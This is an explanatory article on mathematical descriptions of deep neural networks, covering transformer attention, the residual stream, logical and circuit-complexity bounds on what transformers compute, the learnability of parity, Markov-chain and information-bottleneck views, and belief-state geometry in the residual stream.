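# Mathematical theories of representation and dynamics in deep neural networks

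## What does a mathematical theory of a neural network's inner organisation have to describe?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and uses simple operations to transform them in stages into other numbers, such as the odds that the photograph shows a cat. An automatic training procedure adjusts the settings in many small steps until the outputs fit a large body of examples. A network with several stages is called a deep neural network, and today's language models, image recognisers and Go programs all rely on them.

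Training gives a neural network internal structure that no engineer designed. A language model, for example, develops patterns that correspond to a person's name or to the fact that this person plays basketball, and some of these patterns last while the model works through a text. Theories of representation and dynamics try to describe such patterns mathematically. A representation is the pattern by which a network encodes something about its input, and its dynamics are how that pattern changes over time. Candidate descriptions come from several branches of mathematics, but they are hard to compare without some agreement on what "over time" means for a network and what makes a description successful.

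### Neurons, layers and training

The smallest part is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, credit the idea to McCulloch and Pitts, who proposed it as a model of a biological nerve cell. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Their activations form a vector, a list of numbers that can also be treated as a point in space, and the next layer takes that vector as its input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes depth as the number of successive transformations and width as how many numbers are available at a layer.

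A tiny example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons (the ones between input and output) and one output, with all biases set to zero. The function σ is ReLU, a common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1, and the second has −1 and 1. The output is 0.5 times the first activation plus 1 times the second.

When the inputs are 3 and 1, the first hidden neuron computes 3 − 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second computes −3 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The hidden activations are therefore (2, 0), and the output is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 1, which completes one forward pass. With the inputs swapped to 1 and 3, the hidden activations become (0, 2) and the output is 2. So the network outputs the distance between its two inputs when the second is larger, and half that distance when the first is larger.

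Without ReLU, the output would reduce to half of the second input minus the first, which is a linear formula, and no linear formula gives a distance in both directions. A stack of a hundred linear layers would also reduce to a single linear formula, so every deep network needs a nonlinearity, a function that bends somewhere.

Training repairs the fault. A loss function measures how wrong the output is; a simple one is the square of the error. For the inputs 3 and 1 the right answer is 2, the network gives 1, and the loss is 1. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a little way downhill:

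new weights = old weights − η × slope of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only the two output weights change and that η is 0.1. The slope for the first output weight is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4, so the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 0.04. The other output weight doesn't change, because its neuron was inactive on this example and so didn't contribute to the error. More steps bring the first weight closer to 1, the value at which the network computes the distance exactly. Real training adjusts all the layers at once, using backpropagation to compute every slope efficiently.

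The toy has six weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and biases), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Reading them aloud at one a second would take nearly 89,000 years. By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it as the largest model that anyone could download, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

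### Attention and the residual stream

Language models use an arrangement of layers known as the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and every layer then adds two things to that vector:

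x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)
x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The feedforward part resembles the toy network above but is larger, and it processes each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The query corresponds to the information to look for, the key to the information available at that token, and the value is the content to pass on. The head multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, number by number, and sums the products to get a score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. With two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are about 88% and 12%. The head blends the two values in that proportion, applies another learned transformation, and adds the result to the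 current token's vector.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give a simplified example in *Where is the Mind?*. For the text "Michael Jordan plays", one attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feedforward layers at that position combine the two names and retrieve the fact that he plays basketball. Another head carries this fact to the last position, where the model uses it to predict "basketball". The final vector yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

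In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed an account of transformers based on the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Each layer only adds to this vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, freeing space for later use.

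### Three meanings of "over time"

A network changes along three different orderings, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

Training time is measured in weight updates. The state is the full set of weights, which gradient descent changes at each update. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks are unusual among complex systems because researchers know their equations of motion exactly and can record every weight, activation and gradient during training.

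Within one forward pass, the weights stay fixed and the residual stream changes from layer to layer. Depth therefore acts as a kind of time, but one with few steps (80 in Llama 3 70B) and a different rule at each step, because every layer has its own weights. Theorists sometimes treat depth as continuous by taking the number of layers to infinity. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to do this. If each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of layers, the stream changes smoothly. If it shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number, the stream moves randomly, like a particle hit by random knocks. It is still unclear which limit matters more for real networks.

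Generation time runs from token to token. The weights normally stay fixed here too, and the model applies the same ones at every position. The text grows, and so does the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Generation time is an ordering of positions and need not match wall-clock time. A model processes a whole prompt in parallel and only then proceeds one token at a time (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026).

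How much the cache adds to the text is disputed. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than a transcript could. By their count, Llama 3 70B's prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. But *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in standard attention layers the cached keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream. When the team deleted the cache in six models of up to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything from scratch, each model produced the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache.

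The two findings are compatible. Given the weights, an undisturbed transcript determines every internal vector, so the cache holds no extra information. The cache does hold the information in an already processed form, and a theory of how the model uses its past may well need to describe that form. But any claim that a language model's "internal state" persists through a text has to account for the text itself persisting as part of the input.

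### What counts as sustained organisation

Here, "sustained internal organisation" means structure in weights or activations that meets three conditions, so an experiment could show that a network lacks it. The structure must persist after whatever produced it has stopped, recover from small disturbances, and depend on history, so that two systems under identical present conditions can differ because their pasts differed.

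Neuroscientists have run such tests. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reviews work on attractors, which are sets of states towards which all nearby states flow. In one case, a cue indicates which of two actions a mouse should take, then disappears, and the mouse must wait about a second before acting. During the wait, activity in a brain region that prepares movements moves towards one of two patterns, depending on the cue. When experimenters disturb this activity, it either returns to where it was or jumps to the other pattern, and after a jump the mouse makes the wrong movement. Activity can also depend on history in subtler ways. *Neural integrator* presents a model of networks whose units fire at different rates under the same input, depending on whether the input rose or fell to reach its present level.

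Khona and Fiete also warn of a false positive that matters a great deal for transformers. Recovery from a disturbance is weak evidence of self-sustaining activity, because a one-way connection that discards most directions of its input will also erase most disturbances without any such activity. The decisive evidence is that the same states remain across many conditions, including after the specific input is removed.

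A language model rarely meets that condition because the earlier text remains in its context, so the tests need adapting. A researcher can add a vector to the activations for ten tokens, stop, and watch whether the effect fades, but the result depends on how the cache is handled. If the researcher keeps the cache, the disturbed keys and values stay available to every later token. If the researcher rebuilds it from the text, the disturbance survives only through the words the model produced under its influence. These are different kinds of persistence, and researchers have to specify which one they measured.

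A theory also has to specify whether it describes change during training or change while the trained model processes an input. Khona and Fiete note that connection strengths are treated as fixed parameters on short timescales and as changing variables on long ones. A representation that survives thousands of weight updates is sustained in training time, regardless of how the activations behave when the trained model processes a paragraph.

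### Expressing, predicting and explaining

There are four rival families of formalism for describing a network's inner organisation. Discrete logic uses statements that are true or false and exact rules for deriving one from another, as in a computer program. Probability theory assigns weights to uncertain possibilities and gives rules for how evidence should change them. Geometry and linear algebra represent activations as points in a space and describe the directions, distances and shapes in it. Dynamical systems theory starts with a state and a rule for how it changes, and is used to determine where the state goes and whether it settles.

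Saying that a mathematical description "captures" a neural network can mean that it expresses the network's state completely, predicts its behaviour, or explains that behaviour. A gas shows how these standards differ. In principle, one could list the position and velocity of every molecule in a sealed can. The list would express the gas's state completely, but nobody could use it. With the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume, amount and temperature, one can predict that heating the can from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by a tenth, without following a single molecule. The explanation is that pressure comes from molecules striking the walls and temperature reflects their average energy of motion, so a hotter gas pushes harder. Prediction can come well before explanation, as Robert Boyle had a working law for pressure and volume long before physicists had this account.

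It is easy to express a network in a mathematical formalism. The weights and the update rule already describe it completely, and any formalism rich enough to encode arithmetic can restate that description. The universal approximation theorem also shows only that something can be expressed. It guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, but, as Petersen and Zech observe, it leaves open how large that network must be.

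Predicting requires a calculation that someone could carry out. Running a network already gives its output exactly, so a useful prediction covers a network nobody has trained yet or an intervention nobody has tried. Explaining is harder to define. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that a good explanation exposes the structure a network has learned, and equates structure with compressibility. The trained toy network fits that view. The description "it computes the distance between two numbers, with one neuron for each direction" replaces the list of six weights, predicts every output and shows how the network produces it.

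Compression alone does not guarantee understanding, though. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play in noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games. By contrast, researchers had struggled to shrink networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller versions were no easier for a person to read. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt the comparison with a gas, because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. They expect the same obstacle in trained networks, whose weights reflect a complicated world.

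Simon and colleagues, who call their programme learning mechanics, are more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording. They agree that following individual parameters is "all but hopeless" and look instead for network counterparts of the gas law. Their disagreement with Lillicrap and Kording is limited, because they mainly seek coarse statistics of the training process, and Lillicrap and Kording also recommend studying how networks learn. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short description of a finished network's computation could replace the network and still do its job, and a law that predicts the course of training would not resolve that doubt.

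## How much of a network's computation can discrete logic describe?

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a logical model of the neuron. Its output is 1 (true) when it fires and 0 (false) when it stays silent. It fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, the neuron computes AND, because both inputs must be active. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. An inhibiting input, which silences the neuron whenever that input is active, supplies NOT. Combinations of these three gates can compute any function from a fixed number of true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output.

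Loops give a network memory. If an OR neuron receives its own previous output as one input, a single pulse on the other input makes it fire indefinitely. Even the earliest logical models could therefore describe a persisting state. Neurons in modern networks output graded numbers, however, which makes it harder to say how much of their computation can still be described by logic.

### Automata inside recurrent networks

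The standard logical model of a machine with memory is the finite automaton. It has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and incoming symbol. For example, an automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a property called parity. It starts in even, switches state on each 1 and keeps its state on each 0. On the string 10110110 it passes through odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, odd and odd. It correctly ends in odd, since the string has five 1s.

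This table passes two of the three tests for sustained organisation. Its state persists, because a single 1 followed by a million 0s leaves it at "odd". Its state also depends on history, since two copies that are both reading a 0 can be in different states. It fails the third test, recovery from small disturbances, because the table cannot represent a small disturbance, and an error that puts the automaton in the wrong state is never corrected. Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, treats the 0 and 1 of digital computing as an abstraction from transistors, which have two stable physical conditions. The hardware therefore provides a stability that the logic depends on but does not describe.

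Recurrent networks work somewhat like automata. They read one symbol at a time and carry a vector of activations from each symbol to the next. The vector can vary continuously, but in a network trained on a simple task, its values may fall into a few groups that behave like states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) presents an algorithm for finding them. It has the network classify chosen strings, builds an automaton that fits the results, then searches for a string that the two classify differently and uses it to refine the automaton. For networks that a small automaton can represent, the extracted automaton generally matched the network's classifications more than 99% of the time and took seconds or tens of seconds to find.

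*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) recovered faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, a standard set of languages defined by simple rules about strings. Extraction worked better when training continued after the network had reached perfect accuracy, because the extra training compressed the network's internal states.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

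A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so its closest counterpart in logic is a Boolean circuit, a set of gates wired together without loops. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proven results relating the two, concentrating on the circuit classes AC0 and TC0. In both classes, the number of gate layers is fixed regardless of input length, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. TC0 circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

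Majority gates matter for attention because a head can average bits, and comparing that average with 0.5 shows whether most of them are 1. Suppose a head reads the string 10110110, gives all eight positions the same score, and uses each position's bit as its value. Softmax gives each position a weight of 1/8, so the head outputs 5/8, or 0.625. This is above 0.5, so most of the bits are 1.

Parity takes more work, because the right answer flips every time the average rises by 0.125. One method uses eight thresholds. Let T₁ be 1 if the string has at least one 1, T₂ be 1 if it has at least two, and so on. Then:

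parity = T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + T₅ − T₆ + T₇ − T₈

With five 1s this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. A string of 1,000 bits would need 1,000 thresholds, while the automaton uses the same two states for a string of any length. TC0 permits this growth because it allows a bigger circuit for longer inputs.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0 if its precision, the number of bits in each number, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This theorem covers soft attention, the softmax kind used in real models, and averaging hard attention, in which a head splits its attention equally among the top-scoring positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch the proof, which builds a small circuit for each step of each layer and then connects the circuits. The whole circuit has a fixed depth because the number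 of layers is fixed.

The same limit can be stated in logic. First-order logic over strings can express statements such as "there is a position i that holds a b" or "every position holds a b". In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) add a majority quantifier, M, so that "M i. b(i)" means that at least half of the positions hold a b. They prove that for any transformer with logarithmic precision, some sentence of this logic gives the same yes-or-no answer as the transformer on every input. They believe that many sentences of this logic have no equivalent transformer, so the converse probably fails.

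That is a strong result about what can be expressed, but expressing a computation may explain little about it. One corollary is that a transformer's entire computation on a given input reduces to dividing one whole number by another and reading off a single bit of the result. Simple formulas define both numbers, but nobody would learn from the division why the model answered as it did.

### Tighter matches and their assumptions

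TC0 is only an upper bound. For some network designs, there is a logic that can express exactly what the network can compute. One task that helps show how these designs differ is registering, at each position, whether the text is inside a quotation.

In typeset text, where opening and closing quotation marks look different, an attention head can tell whether a quotation is open by attending to the most recent mark and copying whether it was an opening one. This is unique hard attention, in which all the attention goes to one position. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) prove in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that masked transformers with this kind of attention recognize exactly the sets of strings that linear temporal logic can define. Statements in this logic can use words like "since" and "until", as in "there has been an opening mark, and no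 closing mark since". The sets it defines are the star-free languages, which can be built from simpler patterns by concatenation, union and complement, without an operator for "repeat this any number of times". The theorem assumes that a position cannot attend to itself (strict masking) and that the transformer receives no information about position numbers.

Plain typed text opens and closes quotations with the same mark, so a position is inside a quotation when the number of marks so far is odd. Checking this means computing parity, which has no star-free description. Adding the usual sinusoidal position encodings with rational frequencies doesn't help. Yang and colleagues show that these transformers then recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, and parity is not in AC0.

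*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) replaces hard attention with soft attention and holds the precision fixed, as real hardware does. It keeps strict masking and leaves out position signals. The resulting transformers correspond to a temporal logic whose only time operator is "earlier". This logic can express that an opening quotation mark occurred earlier, but not that the quotation has closed since. The matching automata never return to a state once they have left it.

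Training results matched this theorem's predictions. Li and Cotterell trained transformers of exactly this design on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on every task inside the logic. The best runs on two tasks outside the logic scored 87.7% on brackets that open and close one pair at a time, which is the typeset quotation problem, and 52.1% on parity, barely above chance. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% on every task. Unlike these transformers, most commercial language models receive position signals, so their scores could differ.

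Fixed precision is also less limiting in practice than it seems in theory. If an attention head divides its attention equally among too many tokens, each token's share rounds down to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that the limit is about 10⁴² tokens for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and about 100 million for the ordinary 16-bit format. The limit could matter in an 8-bit format, where it falls to roughly 2,000 tokens.

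### Precision, padding and depth

Results from 2025 and 2026 show which of these assumptions matter. Some use padding, which adds blank tokens to the input so that the network has more positions to work in. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show that transformers with averaging hard attention and enough padding can compute everything in TC0. Since TC0 was already an upper bound, these transformers compute exactly TC0. The construction evaluates a logical sentence directly. If the sentence mentions two positions, i and j, and the input has eight tokens, the network gets 64 blanks, one for every pair. Each layer then evaluates one part of the sentence for all 64 pairs at once.

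Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, vary the assumptions about such networks and find that most don't affect expressive power. Soft attention and averaging hard attention are equally expressive. Narrow networks are as expressive as wide ones, provided that each position has enough bits to tell the input positions apart and that a simple program can construct the network for each input length. Precision and depth do affect expressive power. Padded transformers match AC0 if precision is fixed and TC0 if it grows with input length, and repeating a block of layers more times for longer inputs takes them beyond both classes.

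Parity shows how extra layers help. Instead of going through 10110110 bit by bit, a network can combine neighbours. The four pairs have parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, the two halves have 1 and 0, and the whole string has 1. That takes three rounds for eight bits and would take only ten for a thousand. The same trick works for any finite automaton. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), the number of layers needed for a string of length n, assuming averaging hard attention, is:

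layers = 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula 32 layers can run any finite automaton on 64 symbols, and 80 layers, as many as Llama 3 70B has, can do so on 262,144. A task that is impossible at unlimited length may therefore be well within reach at any length a user would try.

To test the formula, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles. A 60-state automaton can do this, but TC0 circuits cannot if a widely held conjecture is true. Doubling the length of the series took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that a theorem from logic had predicted before anyone trained these networks. Doubling the width added only about seven tokens to the length that a six-layer network could handle.

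### Why written reasoning steps help

A language model can also perform more sequential steps by writing down intermediate results, because each new token brings another pass through the layers. For parity, the model can write the running answer after every bit. The latest answer then serves as the automaton's state, and the model needs only that answer and one new bit to compute the next.

The number of steps determines how much this helps. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results, which all assume precision that grows logarithmically. If the number of steps grows as the logarithm of the input length, a soft-attention transformer can solve only problems in TC0. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers with averaging hard attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, soft-attention transformers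 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory.

In the simulation, each generated token records the machine's state, what it wrote on the tape and which way it moved. To read the tape, attention adds up all the moves to get the machine's current location, finds the last time it was there, and retrieves what it wrote. Written steps would also help determine whether a route connects two points in a road network. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a common conjecture implies that TC0 circuits cannot do this, so a fixed-depth transformer could not do it in a single pass either.

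These constructions store all their memory in the transcript. They prove that a transformer, together with the text it generates, can maintain a state indefinitely, but they leave open whether anything persists in the activations apart from the text.

### What gradient descent finds

Training may not find suitable weights even where they exist. It usually fails to find them for parity, even though the logic with majority quantifiers expresses parity easily and researchers have built soft-attention transformers that compute it. Those constructions rely on design choices that standard gradient training cannot use, according to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026).

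The difficulty comes from sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer. Parity's sensitivity is always the length of the string, but majority's depends on how many 1s the string contains. In 10110110, changing any of the five 1s to a 0 removes the majority, while changing a 0 to a 1 has no effect, so the sensitivity is 5. A string with seven 1s and one 0 has a sensitivity of zero.

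*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) connects sensitivity to the shape of the loss. Under uniform attention, changing one bit out of n shifts the average by 1/n. This shift is tiny for a long string, but a network that computes parity has to amplify it into a completely different answer. It can do so through large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its spread. When the spread is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies small differences. It also magnifies small errors in the weights, so the solution lies in a very narrow minimum of the loss, and a slight change to the weights ruins it.

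Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that the minimum of the loss became steadily narrower with length for parity but hardly changed for majority. When the model wrote out the running parity, the minimum stayed wide even at lengths of around 300. Reasoning steps therefore make parity easier to learn, in addition to increasing the model's expressive power. The theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long inputs and doesn't cover the path that training takes.

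Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the weights which compute parity for all lengths fill zero volume in weight space, so a random starting point will almost surely miss them. They conjecture that the weights which compute majority fill a positive volume. The zero-volume result also applies to the function that returns the first bit, yet transformers learn that function reliably at moderate lengths, so a proof about inputs of unlimited length is a poor guide to the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

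Kövér and colleagues also show that small details can affect what a transformer can compute. Practical software adds a tiny constant to the divisor in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. They prove that with this constant, if the weights are bounded and the network must give each answer with some minimum confidence, no single transformer can compute a non-constant function at every input length. This rules out even majority, because the effect of a one-bit difference eventually becomes too small as the input grows. The TC0 theorems do not require a minimum confidence.

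### Is every digital network a finite-state machine?

Logic can arguably describe everything a network does, because any digital network is a finite automaton. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, and a real model reads a limited amount of text, so the model can be in only finitely many states. Apart from the random draw that picks each token, a fixed table determines what comes next.

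The argument is correct, but the table would be too large to be useful. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector at one position has 65,536 bits and can take about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ different values, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those values may never occur, and an automaton can merge states that always lead to the same behaviour. Such merging makes the parity automaton a good explanation, because it sorts all 256 eight-bit strings into two groups. Networks trained on natural language have proved much harder to reduce to automata. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, report that exact extraction methods do not scale to such networks, and that the methods which do scale lose accuracy. They attribute the inaccuracy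 largely to missing rules in the extracted table for moving from one state to another.

Some tasks don't allow any states to be merged. A model that can repeat any 20-digit number it has just read must be in a different state after reading each one, or it would sometimes repeat the wrong number. A table of these states would need 10²⁰ rows. The single rule "repeat the number" describes the same behaviour completely, because it contains a variable that can stand for any of the numbers. First-order logic has such variables, and researchers who search for circuits in trained models are often looking for the parts that carry out a rule like this.

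## Can probability distributions describe a network's internal state?

Every language model outputs a probability distribution. Softmax produces one even in an untrained network, so the output alone is no evidence that the model represents probabilities internally. A model could also have an internal distribution over something the text leaves uncertain. For example, some of its activations might encode how likely "Michael Jordan" is to mean the basketball player and how likely it is to mean the computer scientist of the same name.

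An internal distribution can hold more than the output does. Halfway through a detective novel, the odds for the next word may be the same whether the butler or the gardener is guilty, but the odds for the last chapter are very different. A model that kept only its next-token distribution would lose the clues. (Theorists of training also use distributions over the neurons of very wide networks, but these describe a population of neurons and not what a network has inferred from a text.)

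### A Markov chain over contexts

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any language model with a limited context window is equivalent to a Markov chain whose state is all the text in the window. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest.

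A model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. It can move from 011 only to 110 or 111. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this kind on 40 binary digits and wrote out its entire behaviour as a table with 14 rows and 14 columns. The same table for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, but GPT-3 was trained on only about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

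Most of those contexts are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates how much the table shrinks without them. The number of remaining contexts still grows exponentially with the length of the window. Even if only ten tokens could plausibly follow at each point, a window of 2,048 tokens would allow more than 10²⁰⁵⁰ contexts.

The chain does yield one general theorem. If the model generates text for long enough, the share of time it spends in each context settles to fixed values that are the same for every prompt. How soon this happens depends on temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more predictable when lowered. The 14-state model needed about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and 30 at 2, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps.

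The theorem has no practical use for a real model. Its guarantee depends on the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another within one window's length of new text. GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible full windows, so that probability is at most 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the guarantee is uninformative until the model has generated more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens. The chain describes the model's behaviour completely but is useless for predicting a conversation.

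### The information bottleneck dispute

The chain also ignores activations. Its states are texts, so two networks with identical outputs form the same chain even if they work differently inside. An older research programme applied probability to the activations themselves, using mutual information, which counts in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training pushes a layer's activations T towards the lowest possible value of

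I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

where the first term is the information about the input X, the second is the information about the right answer Y, and β sets how much the second counts against the first. A layer that helps to recognise cats should keep the shape of the ears and discard the colour of the sofa.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then reported, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, layers gain information about both the input and the answer. In the compression phase, they lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that compression explains why networks do well on new examples, and that it comes from the randomness of training, which uses a random sample of the data for each update.

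Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that none of this holds in general. The first problem is measuring mutual information. A network without added noise computes its activations exactly from the input, so if the activations vary continuously, their mutual information with the input is usually infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, the output range of the tanh function their networks used.

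Saxe and colleagues showed how binning affects the measured information in a single hidden neuron that multiplies a random input by a weight. While the weight is small, the activations are close to zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly every tanh activation is close to −1 or 1, so the measured information falls to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps rising as the weight grows.

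Saxe and colleagues found the same behavior in full networks. The compression phase appeared when they repeated the original experiment, but disappeared from the hidden layers when they replaced tanh with ReLU. Tanh networks still compressed when every update used the whole dataset, which rules out randomness in the updates as the cause. Some networks did well on new examples without compressing, and others compressed while overfitting. Networks discarded information about irrelevant inputs while learning the relevant ones, not in a later phase. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) removed the need for arbitrary bins by studying networks whose activations can take only a limited set of values. Among hidden layers, only the last one in tanh networks compressed, and none did in ReLU networks.

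Researchers have since applied the idea to larger models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report two phases in the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2, an open language model, though the 1-billion version never compressed much. Across 47 models, the ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text correlated at 0.52 with benchmark scores. Their estimate assigns each activation vector to a blend of randomly chosen reference directions, a softer kind of binning, so the objection about arbitrary measurement still partly applies. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds that residual connections tend to inhibit compression in transformers. Even an exact measurement of the amount of information would not show what that information is about.

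### What a belief state contains

The theory of optimal prediction specifies exactly which information about the past is worth keeping. It assumes that a hidden process generates the data. For example, the process might be a machine with two hidden states, A and B. At each step, it emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. Between steps, it switches states with probability 0.1. An observer sees the digits but never the state.

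Suppose the observer starts with even odds and sees a 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of each state by the probability that this state would emit a 1, then rescales:

belief in A = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

Before the next digit the machine may switch, which pulls the belief back towards even odds:

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

A second 1 then raises it again:

(0.682 × 0.8) / (0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3) = 0.851

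This number is the belief state. It gives a 69% chance that the next digit is a 1 and determines the probability of every longer continuation, so the observer can forget the digits and keep only the belief. If the next digit is a 0, the belief drops to 0.504. One 0 almost cancels two 1s here because a 0 is stronger evidence for B than a 1 is for A.

Belief states group histories much as the states of a finite automaton do. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for future observations, so a predictor doesn't need to distinguish them. But a belief can take infinitely many values, so there may be infinitely many states.

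### Belief states inside a transformer

With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete uncertainty. Each new token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside itself, so long sequences can produce a fractal of copies within copies. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this fractal to test for belief states in a network, since a network is unlikely to contain such an intricate pattern by accident.

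Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and is paired with one token, which it produces 85% of the time. They trained a transformer to predict the next token, with four layers, one attention head in each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. For every possible input they calculated the correct belief b and recorded the activations a. Then they used linear regression to find the fixed weights W and offset c that best fit

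b ≈ Wa + c

The fitted points reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 in a probability.

A regression on 64 numbers can find patterns that aren't there, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which means the architecture alone did not produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

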